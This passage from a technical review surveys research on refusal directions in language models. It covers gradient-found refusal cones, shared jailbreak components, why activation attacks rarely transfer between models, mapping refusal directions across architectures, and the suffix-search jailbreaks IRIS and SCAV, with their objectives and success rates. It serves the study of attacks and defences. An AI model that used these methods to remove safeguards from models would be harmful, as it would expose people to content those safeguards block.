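The claim that a single direction mediates refusal could mean that one direction is enough to control it, or that only one direction can. Ablation and addition test whether one direction is enough. They provide little evidence about whether other directions would also work, and later experiments found other directions that control refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions with gradients instead of averages. They began with a random vector and adjusted it until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it left replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They then looked for sets of perpendicular vectors *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ for which every combination

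*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0,

also controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. The weights cannot be negative because reversing a vector would push the model towards compliance. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models tested. In the Qwen2.5 family, more of the directions sampled from a cone failed as its dimension grew, and performance fell faster in the smaller models.

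Perpendicular directions can still act on the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one such direction changed how strongly another appeared in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

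Several directions at least approximately met this condition and still removed refusals far more often than random vectors did, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. This suggests that they were not all versions of one mechanism, because removing the second and third should then have added little.

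It is less clear that the model uses all these directions when it refuses an ordinary request. With thousands of dimensions available, an optimiser may find vectors that force a behaviour in a way no real prompt would. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to look for suffixes that would suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes they found did suppress it, which shows that text can affect the direction, and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But the search also rewarded the usual affirmative opening to the reply, so suppressing the direction may not have caused the jailbreaks. In addition, all the directions were trained on the same example replies. The harmful answers among these came from a model with the original difference-in-means direction removed, and the refusals came from a model with it added. The training may therefore have missed mechanisms that produce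 different replies.

Piras and colleagues instead looked for several closely related directions. They used a self-organising map, a clustering method that spreads a grid of points through a cloud of data while keeping neighbours on the grid close together. They placed 16 points among the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the mean activation for harmless requests from each, which gave 16 candidate directions. With only one point, this procedure gives the difference in means. An automated search then tried combinations of two to seven directions and kept the most successful. The table gives success rates on HarmBench. The optimised single direction comes from Wollschläger and colleagues' method.

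| Model | One direction (means) | One direction (optimised) | Two directions | Best of two to seven | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 88.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen-14B | 74.8% | 45.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.7% | 40.3% |
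| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.0% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 96.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B with a defence | 5.0% | 1.3% | 16.4% | 25.8% | 0.6% |

Removing several directions worked best on every model, but the reason seems to vary. On Gemma, a better single direction closed most of the gap, so the main problem was a poor estimate of the direction. Llama 2 provides the strongest evidence that several directions are needed, because removing either single direction failed almost completely, while removing seven together reached 59.1%.

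The comparison is biased towards multiple directions, however. The search tested up to 512 combinations and scored each one by its success on a validation set, while the difference-in-means direction got no such search. The table's fifth column also uses whichever number of directions did best on the test. Some of the advantage may therefore come from trying many more options. I expect that to matter least on Llama 3, where the gap between one direction and two is very large.

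Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, later studied how many directions it takes before adding more stops helping. They tested one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and counted a success only if the reply was also coherent. On both models, a single direction did nearly as well as five at causing and removing the refusals that come from safety training. Three extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. On Qwen, ablating three or more directions began to make the replies incoherent.

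This is compatible with Piras and colleagues' result for Qwen2.5-3B, where one direction already reached 88.1%. Wang and colleagues did not test Llama 2 or the original Llama 3, where one direction did much worse. When they instructed the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, the resulting refusals were much harder to remove, and five directions could not reliably control them.

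Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal on three models. On Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, so they were related but far from identical. Even so, adding almost any of the 11 made a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed in how they made the model refuse. For instance, one led it to stress that it wasn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

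The differences between categories were clearer under ablation. On a shared set of refused prompts, most single-category directions removed fewer than a quarter of the refusals. A single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 87.1% on Qwen-7B, 69.5% on Llama-3-8B and 81.1% on Gemma-2-9B. So one direction can remove most refusals if the examples used to compute it are varied enough, even though refusal has a more complicated structure.

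*Over-refusal*, in which a model refuses a harmless request that looks dangerous, may be even more complicated. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for over-refusal vary along more dimensions than those for refusals of harmful requests. The structure may also depend on training, since *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links more varied refusal openings to weaker ablation attacks.

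### Whether different jailbreaks share a component

Ablation changes a model's activations directly. Jailbreaks written as text have to change them through the prompt, and a role-play story might do this quite differently from a GCG suffix. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) compared 26 types of jailbreak, including these two, using 352 harmful requests.

For each effective type of jailbreak, the researchers computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activation when that jailbreak is added to a request. On four models that are fairly easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different types had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. The researchers then reran prompts that had jailbroken a model, subtracting a jailbreak vector from the activations during the run. Subtracting a vector from one type made the model refuse prompts of other types, including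 GCG suffixes. The paper calls this transferability, but the transfer is between types of jailbreak on one model, not between models.

Ball and colleagues suspected that the common factor was a weaker internal signal that the request is harmful. They computed a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful questions and harmless rewrites, again with a difference in means. Successful jailbreaks generally made the activations at the end of the request less similar to this direction. To see how much this reduced similarity explained, they removed the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeated the experiment. The table shows how many previously successful jailbreaks still worked after each kind of subtraction.

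| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

Removing the harmfulness component eliminated roughly 70% of the jailbreak vectors' advantage over a random vector on Vicuna and Llama 2, about half on Qwen, and almost none on MPT. The Llama 2 figures come from only 37 prompts. The jailbreaks that lowered the harmfulness signal most were not the ones that succeeded most often. Weakening this signal seems to be a large part of what the jailbreaks share on some models, but something else is clearly involved too.

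The subtraction experiment doesn't fully establish a shared mechanism, because subtracting a jailbreak vector could block a jailbreak without reversing what that jailbreak did. In every model whose directions the researchers compared, except MPT, the jailbreak vectors point partly away from harmfulness, so subtracting one pushes the activations towards it. That push makes a model refuse even harmless questions. The random vectors control for general disruption but not for a push towards refusal. In a second experiment, adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests made models comply much more often than adding random ones, which somewhat strengthens the evidence for a shared mechanism.

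It is also unclear whether the harmfulness direction represents harm or the decision to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for the two. They located harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the template markers that follow it, and showed that a jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Ball and colleagues' main measurement, taken at the end of the instruction, may mix the two. When they averaged over all the request's tokens instead, the drop in harmfulness was smaller on every model except MPT.

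## Why perturbations of activations rarely carry over to another model

A researcher can compute a refusal direction on one model and subtract it from the activations of any other model of the same width (the length of its activation vectors), but this rarely does anything useful. Gupta and colleagues claim that attacks on the input can transfer between models, while attacks on representations usually can't. They give a short proof for an idealised case, then test the claim on image classifiers, language models and vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

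### Two networks with the same outputs

The source network in the proof is the simplified one described earlier, whose output is *w*·φ(*x*). To build a target network, take any invertible matrix *Q*, replace the representation with *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and replace the weights with *Q*ᵀ*w*. The target's output is

(*Q*ᵀ*w*)·(*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*)) = *w*ᵀ*QQ*⁻¹φ(*x*) = *w*·φ(*x*)

The two matrices cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input even though their internal vectors differ.

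An attack on the input changes *x* to *x* + δ. Both networks give the same output for every input, including *x* + δ, so the attack has the same effect on both.

An attack on the representation adds δ to the internal vector instead. This changes the source's output by *w*·δ. The target's output becomes

(*Q*ᵀ*w*)·(*Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) + δ) = *w*·φ(*x*) + *w*·(*Q*δ)

so it changes by *w*·(*Q*δ). The attack has the same effect on both networks only if

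*w*·(*Q*δ) = *w*·δ

This can happen by chance for a particular δ, but it holds for every δ only if *w*ᵀ*Q* = *w*ᵀ, which most matrices *Q* don't satisfy.

Suppose *w* = (3, 4) and φ(*x*) = (2, 1), so the source's output is 10. Let *Q* be a quarter turn anticlockwise. The target then has the representation (1, −2) and the weights (4, −3), so its output is also 10. The best perturbation of length 1 against the source is (0.6, 0.8), which raises the output by 5. Adding the same vector to the target's representation changes its output by 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. The target is just as vulnerable, but to a different vector, (0.8, −0.6).

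A quarter turn is the worst case in two dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions nearly every rotation is almost as bad. Gupta and colleagues take *Q* to be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, and let the attacker choose the most effective δ of a given length, which points along *w*. The fraction of the effect that survives on the target is then

*R* = *w*·(*Qw*)/‖*w*‖²

which is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. Since *Qw* is equally likely to point anywhere, *R* behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. In *H* dimensions its mean is 0, its average absolute value is about √(2/π*H*), and the probability that its absolute value reaches *t* is at most 2 exp(−(*H* − 1)*t*²/2).

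Many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have a width of 4,096. At that width the average absolute value of *R* is about 0.012, and the probability of reaching even 0.1 is below 3 in a billion. The sign of *R* is a coin toss, so half the time the small effect that remains pushes the target the wrong way. A stronger perturbation wouldn't help much. To make up for a ratio of 0.012 it would have to be about 80 times as long, and in a real model a vector that size would probably wreck the output. (*R* compares changes in output, so it is not the same as the transfer ratio γ, which compares success rates.)

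The proof shows that two models can behave identically without being vulnerable to the same internal vector. It also shows that input attacks transfer perfectly, but this follows directly from the assumption that the networks agree on every input, however strange. Real models don't, which is why GCG suffixes transfer inconsistently. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation, so experiments are needed to determine how closely they resemble rotated copies of each other.

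### Classifiers and soft prompts

Networks that differ only in their random seed are the closest real counterpart to the proof. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks, a standard design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. All ten reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers then took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them to another chosen class. They added the perturbation to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers.

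Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that weren't used to find them, but activation perturbations worked on the source networks and mostly failed on others. Neither allowing larger activation perturbations nor optimising them on as many as seven networks at once improved transfer. Perturbations at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' activations have had less chance to diverge by then.

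For language models, the researchers used soft prompts. These consist of vectors that only fit models of the same width, so the researchers sorted eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families into three groups by width. They optimised a soft prompt on one model, inserted it into the others in its group and tested it on harmful requests they had not used in the optimisation. GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how much useful help it gave with the request. The researchers repeated the attack five times on each model. The soft prompts mostly did not increase harmful output in models they were not optimised on.

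Gupta and colleagues list the instability of their soft prompts as a limitation. Repeating the search on the same source model with a different random seed could produce a much stronger or weaker soft prompt, and a weak one has little effect to transfer. But soft prompts that worked well on their source model also failed on other models, so instability can't fully explain the poor transfer. The comparison with text is also indirect, because Gupta and colleagues cite the 2023 GCG results instead of running GCG on the same eight models with the same judge. Their experiment therefore doesn't measure how much better text would have done on those models.

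### Image jailbreaks

Gupta and colleagues began with the puzzle of why image jailbreaks rarely transfer between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested such attacks on more than 40 open models. Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder that turns an image into vectors, a small network called a projector that converts them into vectors a language model can take in, and the language model, which writes the reply. The researchers adjusted an image's pixels by gradient descent to make harmful answers more likely. The images always worked on the model they were optimised on but almost never on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Optimising an image on eight models at once took about as many steps as optimising it on one, but the image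 still failed on models outside the eight.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found the same with Chameleon, a family of Meta models that has no projector and converts images into tokens. This conversion involves rounding, which blocks gradients, so the researchers trained a small network to approximate it during the search. Some of their images worked only with that approximation in place, so they provide little evidence about transfer. A second set still jailbroke Chameleon-7B on 47.5% of requests after the normal conversion. That set never worked on the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a different design, it succeeded on 10.0% of requests, compared with 8.8% for no attack.

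The best GCG suffix from Chameleon-7B reached 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6, but text was not reliably better. Another GCG suffix, optimised over more requests, scored 7.5% on LLaVA-1.6, and no GCG suffix exceeded 6.3% on Chameleon-30B.

Gupta and colleagues propose that an image is more like a soft prompt than like text. The language model receives only the vectors that the projector makes from the pixels, and separately trained projectors produce different vectors. They tested this in two ways, both on models with projectors.

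In the first test they used GCG to optimise text suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tried each suffix on 14 others, without giving any of them an image. The same suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. Transfer seemed stronger when the models shared a language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference. Text transferred much better than images had in the same family of models. But the test was fairly easy, because a vision-language model without an image is little more than a fine-tuned language model, and several of the 14 were built on the same one.

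The second test skipped the projector. It started from the vectors the projector had produced for an image and optimised them directly against the language model. These vectors did transfer to other models, which suggests that the projector was the obstacle. The result also complicates the rule that attacks on representations rarely transfer, because this one did. The models' activations for ordinary images were not very similar at that point, so low measured similarity did not rule out transfer.

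The proof doesn't explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer. An image is part of the input, so the proof implies that an attack that changes its pixels should transfer between networks that compute the same function. The failure to transfer means that these models respond differently to the same altered image. The claim that projectors are responsible rests on the experiments.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. There are at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible GCG suffixes of 20 tokens, but the images in their study could take roughly 10^2,000,000 values, so an optimiser can easily find an image that exploits the quirks of one model or of eight at once. This would also explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one.

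Later work supports this second explanation. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) restricted the search to images that kept working after random shifts and rotations, and rewarded replies with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. A single image optimised on one open model succeeded on an average of 52% of harmful requests across five other open models, compared with 6% without an attack. On three small commercial models, tested on a set that left out the most harmful requests, the average was 32%, compared with 20% without an attack.

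The attack also adds a text instruction, which accounts for some of its success. On LLaVA-1.6, the instruction alone worked 91% of the time. On the other three open models in that comparison, it averaged 4% alone and 46% with the image. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, report success with images on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this is not pure transfer because they guided the search with classifiers trained on each target's own responses.

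### Models whose activations line up

Even in the 2024 experiments, images transferred between models that were nearly the same. Schaeffer and colleagues took four vision-language models with identical starting weights and trained one on a basic dataset and three on that dataset plus more data. An image optimised on the basic model scored about 87.5% on that model, on a scale that combined harmfulness and helpfulness. On the other three, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Further training weakened the effect. An image optimised on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% for no attack.

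Optimising images on eight near-identical models brought the score on a ninth close to the maximum. The exception was a model whose developers had trained the projector alone before training it with the language model. No image transferred to it, which fits the view that the projector matters for transfer.

Gupta and colleagues looked for the same effect with soft prompts. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on three datasets and saved a copy every 200 steps up to step 800, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts consistently transferred among these models, and many worked as well on the target as on the source. This was true both within a training run and across datasets.

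The obvious reason is that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning barely change a model's activations. The researchers ran pairs of models on 100 ordinary web texts and compared their activations for each text. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 between any two of the 13 models and below 0.05 between independently developed models.

They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of texts relative to one another. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned models and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. Some independent pairs scored almost as high as the fine-tuned ones, although soft prompts hardly ever transferred between independent models. The proof shows how this can happen. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves CKA unchanged because it preserves the texts' relative arrangement, but the same vector then has a different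 effect. A vector can be moved between two models unchanged only if they use the same coordinates, which cosine similarity tests more directly.

Gupta and colleagues describe both measures as heuristic and don't claim that either is enough to predict transfer. They also say that attacks on representations might transfer more widely in future, since some researchers argue that models' representations converge as the models grow. But convergence on the same geometry would not be enough for these attacks to transfer if each model still had its own coordinates. Convergence might matter more for text jailbreaks, which Angell and colleagues find tend to be shared by models with similar neighbours among their activations.

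### Mapping a refusal direction into another model

If two models have the same geometry in different coordinates, an attacker should be able to convert a vector from one to the other. In the two-network example, an attacker who knows *Q* can add *Q*⁻¹δ to the target instead of δ. The effect is (*Q*ᵀ*w*)·(*Q*⁻¹δ) = *w*·δ, the same as on the source. For the quarter turn, this converts (0.6, 0.8) into (0.8, −0.6), the vector that works best on the target.

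With real models, researchers have to estimate the map from data. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) does this between models with quite different designs. Most language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets each token's vector draw on those of earlier tokens. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention and carries information forward in a running summary it updates at each token. RWKV-6 uses another kind of running summary, and Zamba2 mixes state-space layers with attention.

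To fit a map, Bosco and Srinivasan ran the source and target models on the same harmful and harmless prompts and recorded an activation from each model for every prompt. Let *X*ₛ hold the source's activations, one column per prompt, and *X*ₜ the target's. They fitted two kinds of map. The more flexible one, from ridge regression, is the matrix *W* that minimises

‖*WX*ₛ − *X*ₜ‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

where the second term keeps the entries of *W* small. The stricter one, known as the orthogonal Procrustes solution, minimises ‖*RX*ₛ − *X*ₜ‖ over matrices *R* that can rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. They then multiplied the source's refusal direction by the matrix and ablated the result in the target.

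The rotation worked only when every dimension of the activations was on a common scale. Without scaling, the fit mostly matched the dimensions with the largest values. The refusal direction mapped from Mistral-7B to Falcon-Mamba then had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, and ablating the mapped direction had little effect. With scaling, the similarity was 0.998.

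The table shows the share of harmful requests for which a safety classifier judged the target model's reply unsafe. The rotation produced all the mapped directions in the table.

| Target | Source | No ablation | Mapped refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
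| Zamba2, state-space layers | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

On Falcon-Mamba, ablating the model's own refusal direction gave a success rate of 41.5%, so the imported direction did at least as well. The effect was less specific on RWKV-6, where ablating a random direction also broke nearly a third of refusals, and it was too small to be conclusive at Zamba2's attention layers. The flexible map also worked in reverse, with a direction from Falcon-Mamba raising the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 2.5% to 79.0% when ablated. With the rotation, a direction from Falcon-Mamba appeared to succeed on 92.5% of requests to Mistral-7B, but only 3.0% of the replies were coherent, so Bosco and Srinivasan do not count that result as evidence.

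The random directions in these tests went through the same map as the refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan had found that the flexible map tilts everything towards refusal, so even a random source direction could have a cosine similarity of 0.515 to the target's refusal direction after mapping. They therefore removed the component of each mapped random direction along the target's own refusal direction. The control shows that ablating an arbitrary direction usually has much less effect. It can't show that the source's refusal direction was essential, because the flexible map might have produced something similar from another starting point.

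Bosco and Srinivasan used the rotation to address this objection, arguing that a map that can only rotate cannot construct a new direction. That claim seems too strong, because a rotation can carry any single direction onto any other. They also fitted theirs to a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, which would tend to line up the two models' harmful-minus-harmless differences even if little else matched.

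Two further checks are more informative. Both used the rotation to map a harm probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether a request is harmful, to the target model. When the rotation was fitted to mismatched pairs, with the two models' activations coming from different prompts, the mapped probe did worse than chance. When one category of harmful request was left out of the fitting, the mapped probe still did nearly as well on that category as a probe trained on the target, and both probes did poorly on the same categories. So the rotation captures something about harm that extends beyond the examples used to fit it.

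Without a map, the source's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with the target's, roughly what the proof gives for a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions. This is why copying the direction to the target unchanged achieves nothing.

An attacker can't use mapping on a closed model, because fitting the map requires the target's activations and ablating the mapped direction requires changing its activations or weights. Someone with that access could compute the target's own refusal direction instead. Bosco and Srinivasan expect their method to help attackers mainly with open models of unfamiliar design, which have few established tools for removing refusal. For defenders, a mapped direction is useful when labelled examples for the new model are scarce. On Falcon-Mamba, at a 5% false-alarm rate, a direction mapped from Llama flagged 74.2% of harmful prompts in a category absent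 from the examples, compared with 62.8% for a direction computed on Falcon-Mamba itself from the same few examples.

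## IRIS: searching for text that suppresses the refusal direction

Directional ablation works only on a model whose activations or weights the attacker can edit. IRIS avoids this limit by using one open model's refusal direction to guide a search for text, which the attacker can send to any other model. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* after noticing that some ordinary GCG suffixes worked on far more requests than they were optimised for.

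### One suffix that beats fifty

Huang and colleagues took 50 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests released with GCG, and optimised a separate suffix for each. They then tried every suffix on all 50 requests, with the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The results form a grid with a row for each request and a column for each suffix. Let *J*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if suffix *j* works on request *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The grid gives three success rates:

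- own request: (1/50) Σᵢ *J*(*i*, *i*), the diagonal of the grid
- average suffix: (1/2500) Σᵢ Σⱼ *J*(*i*, *j*), the whole grid
- best single suffix: maxⱼ (1/50) Σᵢ *J*(*i*, *j*), the best column

The best single suffix had a higher success rate than the own-request rate, even though the own-request rate should be the highest because it tests each suffix on the request it was made for. With Llama 2 as both source and target, the own-request rate was 34%, while the best of the 50 suffixes reached 88%. On Llama 3, the two rates were 2% and 18%.

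Choosing the best of 50 columns slightly overstates how well the chosen suffix works, since it may have done well on those particular requests by luck. But the chosen Llama 2 suffix also worked on 80% of 50 requests from a different dataset, so luck explains only a small part of its success.

The size of the effect on the other three open models is less certain, because the same figures appear under different models in different tables of the paper. If the labels used in most of the tables are right, choosing the best suffix raised the success rate from 50% to 82% on Vicuna, from 92% to 100% on one version of Mistral-7B and from 78% to 80% on another. The effect would then be large only where the separate searches had often failed.

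Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest, a small minority, worked on 20–60%.

This gives attackers an alternative to optimising one shared suffix over many requests. Optimising a suffix over ten requests takes about as much computation as ten separate searches. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same amount of computation. At least one of the ten separate suffixes outperformed the shared suffix in all three runs on Qwen2.5 and in two of three on Llama 3.1, but in none on Gemma 2.

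### Why some suffixes are universal

This is partly because GCG often misses the best suffix for a request, as Zou and colleagues' results on Llama 2 had suggested. Huang and colleagues restarted GCG with ten random seeds and found that suffixes for the same request varied widely in how many other requests they worked on. Choosing the best of 50 takes advantage of this variation.

The request used in the search also matters. Huang and colleagues picked the five requests whose suffixes were most universal in one run and the five whose suffixes were least universal, then repeated the searches with other seeds. The first group again produced better suffixes, and the difference was statistically significant, so the first result was probably not due to chance.

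They also suspect that GCG's objective is badly suited to the task. They report that a randomly chosen suffix does better on a request than the suffix optimised for it, which would mean that aiming directly at the request is counterproductive. The evidence for this is weaker, because in an appendix table the average suffix scores well below the own-request rate on all five models, although the table may include suffixes from other source models. The same table shows that success on the original request is a bad way to pick a suffix. On Llama 3, the best suffix that had worked on its own request reached 6% overall, compared with 18% for the best one that had failed on its own request.

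Ben-Tov and colleagues trace the effect of universal suffixes to attention. When they stopped the chat-template tokens just before the reply from attending to the suffix, almost every successful jailbreak failed. In some layers, nearly all of the attention output at the last of these tokens came from the suffix, and almost none came from the harmful request. Suffixes that dominated this output more strongly also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in one of the later layers.

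Adding a reward for this dominance to GCG's loss raised the average suffix's success from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5. These figures measure universality on the source model, not transfer. They show that an objective based on a model's internals can find better suffixes than one based only on its output.

### The two parts of the IRIS objective

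Huang and colleagues guessed that universal suffixes work by switching off refusal in general, instead of forcing one particular reply. IRIS, short for "Inhibiting Refusals for Improved Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Suffix", makes this an explicit goal of the search. In schematic form, it looks for the suffix *s* that minimises

*L*(*s*) = −(1 − β) log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) + β Σₕ (r̂·*h*)²

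where *x* is the request, *y* is a chosen response, r̂ is the refusal direction and β sets the balance between the two parts. The sum runs over the activations *h* at the last input token in every layer.

The first part is GCG's objective, except that the response *y* is what the source model writes when the researchers ablate its refusal direction, rather than a stock phrase such as "Sure, here is". The search therefore aims for a reply in the model's own style, which avoids the problem Yang and colleagues found with openings that a model would never normally produce.

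The second part of the objective penalises the square of the activation's component along the refusal direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful request had a component of 9 and the harmless one 2.6, so their penalties would be 81 and about 6.8. A suffix that reduced the harmful request's component to that of the harmless one would remove most of the penalty. Squaring also penalises large negative values, so the penalty is lowest when the component is zero, which is the value ablation gives it. But a suffix can only bring the component close to zero at the one position the objective measures, and only as far as the available tokens allow.

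The refusal term of Zhou and colleagues lowers the probability of common refusal phrases in the output. IRIS instead acts on the model's state before the model writes anything, so it doesn't depend on a list of phrases.

The attacker uses only the source model to find the refusal direction, produce the response *y* and compute the loss. These steps require the model's weights, but the result is text. IRIS is therefore a representation-guided text attack, although it uses ablation twice.

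On Llama 3, GCG suffixes succeeded on 2% of the requests they were optimized for. Adding the IRIS penalty, with a stock opening as the target response, raised the rate to 50%. Using the model's own ablated reply as the target instead raised it to 58%, so most of the gain on the source model came from the penalty. Combining the penalty with a target response worked better than using either alone. This is consistent with a later result from Cakar and colleagues, whose activation-only suffixes for Llama 2 scored at most 9% with the stricter judges. The 58% is probably somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues chose the layer, the balance between penalty and target, and the type of response by how well they worked on Llama 3.

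They also checked whether the suffixes suppress the refusal direction, as the penalty is meant to make them do. In the later layers, activations for harmful requests were much more similar to the refusal direction than activations for harmless ones, and adding an IRIS suffix to the harmful requests lowered the similarity almost to the harmless level. The check used only suffixes that had produced a jailbreak, so it can't show how often a suffix suppresses the direction but the model still refuses.

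### SCAV, an earlier attack guided by activations

IRIS was not the first method of this kind. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, had used a linear classifier where IRIS uses the refusal direction. They trained it to predict from an activation *e* whether a request is malicious:

*P*(*e*) = sigmoid(*w*·*e* + *b*)

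where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On Vicuna and Llama 2, the classifier was over 95% accurate from the tenth or eleventh layer onwards. The method, called SCAV (Safety Concept Activation Vector), can change activations directly or search for a prompt. The prompt search minimises

*P*(*e*ₛ) × ‖*e*ₛ − *e*‖

where *e* is the last-layer activation for the plain request and *e*ₛ is the activation with the attack prompt added. The first factor makes the request look safe to the classifier. The second keeps the activation close to its original value, so that the reply stays coherent and on topic. A product is a slightly odd choice, because a prompt that changed nothing would also bring it to zero.

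SCAV searches with AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm. AutoDAN starts from a human-written jailbreak template, creates many variants, keeps those with the best scores and recombines them. It needs only a score for each variant, so researchers can replace its usual objective with another. Its prompts are readable text and much longer than GCG's suffixes.

Xu and colleagues found that SCAV prompts from Llama 2 transferred to GPT-4 Turbo better than AutoDAN's, and that the gap was larger on requests from AdvBench than on those from StrongREJECT. With the 13B version of Llama 2 as the source and GPT-4 as the judge, SCAV got useful answers to 60% of 50 AdvBench requests and AutoDAN to 24%. On 50 StrongREJECT requests, the rates were 22% and 16%. Xu and colleagues list as a limitation that they don't explain why the prompts transfer.

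The paper also reports that SCAV's direct changes to activations sometimes transfer between open models, which seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' findings. But the only measure of success for these transfers was the absence of refusal phrases, so a vector that merely disrupted the target model could count as a success.

### Transfer from Llama 3 to other open models

Huang and colleagues developed all their IRIS attacks on Llama 3. The table gives success rates on open models when each suffix or prompt is used with the request it was developed for.

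| Target | GCG | AutoDAN | SCAV | IRIS with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (source) | 2% | 2% | 4% | 58% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Vicuna | 12% | 14% | 30% | 82% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 44% | 4% | 12% | 90% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 8% | 12% | 16% | 90% |

IRIS did better than the other methods on every target, though it still failed on more than nine in ten requests to Llama 2. The other methods look weak partly because the tests included system prompts, most of which told the model to avoid harmful content. In one comparison, removing the system prompts raised AutoDAN's success rate from 0% to 32%.

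The transfer ratio is misleading here. On Vicuna, IRIS has a ratio of 1.4 and GCG has a ratio of 6, because GCG almost never worked on Llama 3. A ratio above 1 means only that the target is easier to jailbreak than the source. IRIS suffixes have higher raw success rates on every model, but these rates don't establish whether the suffixes lose less of their effect when transferred.

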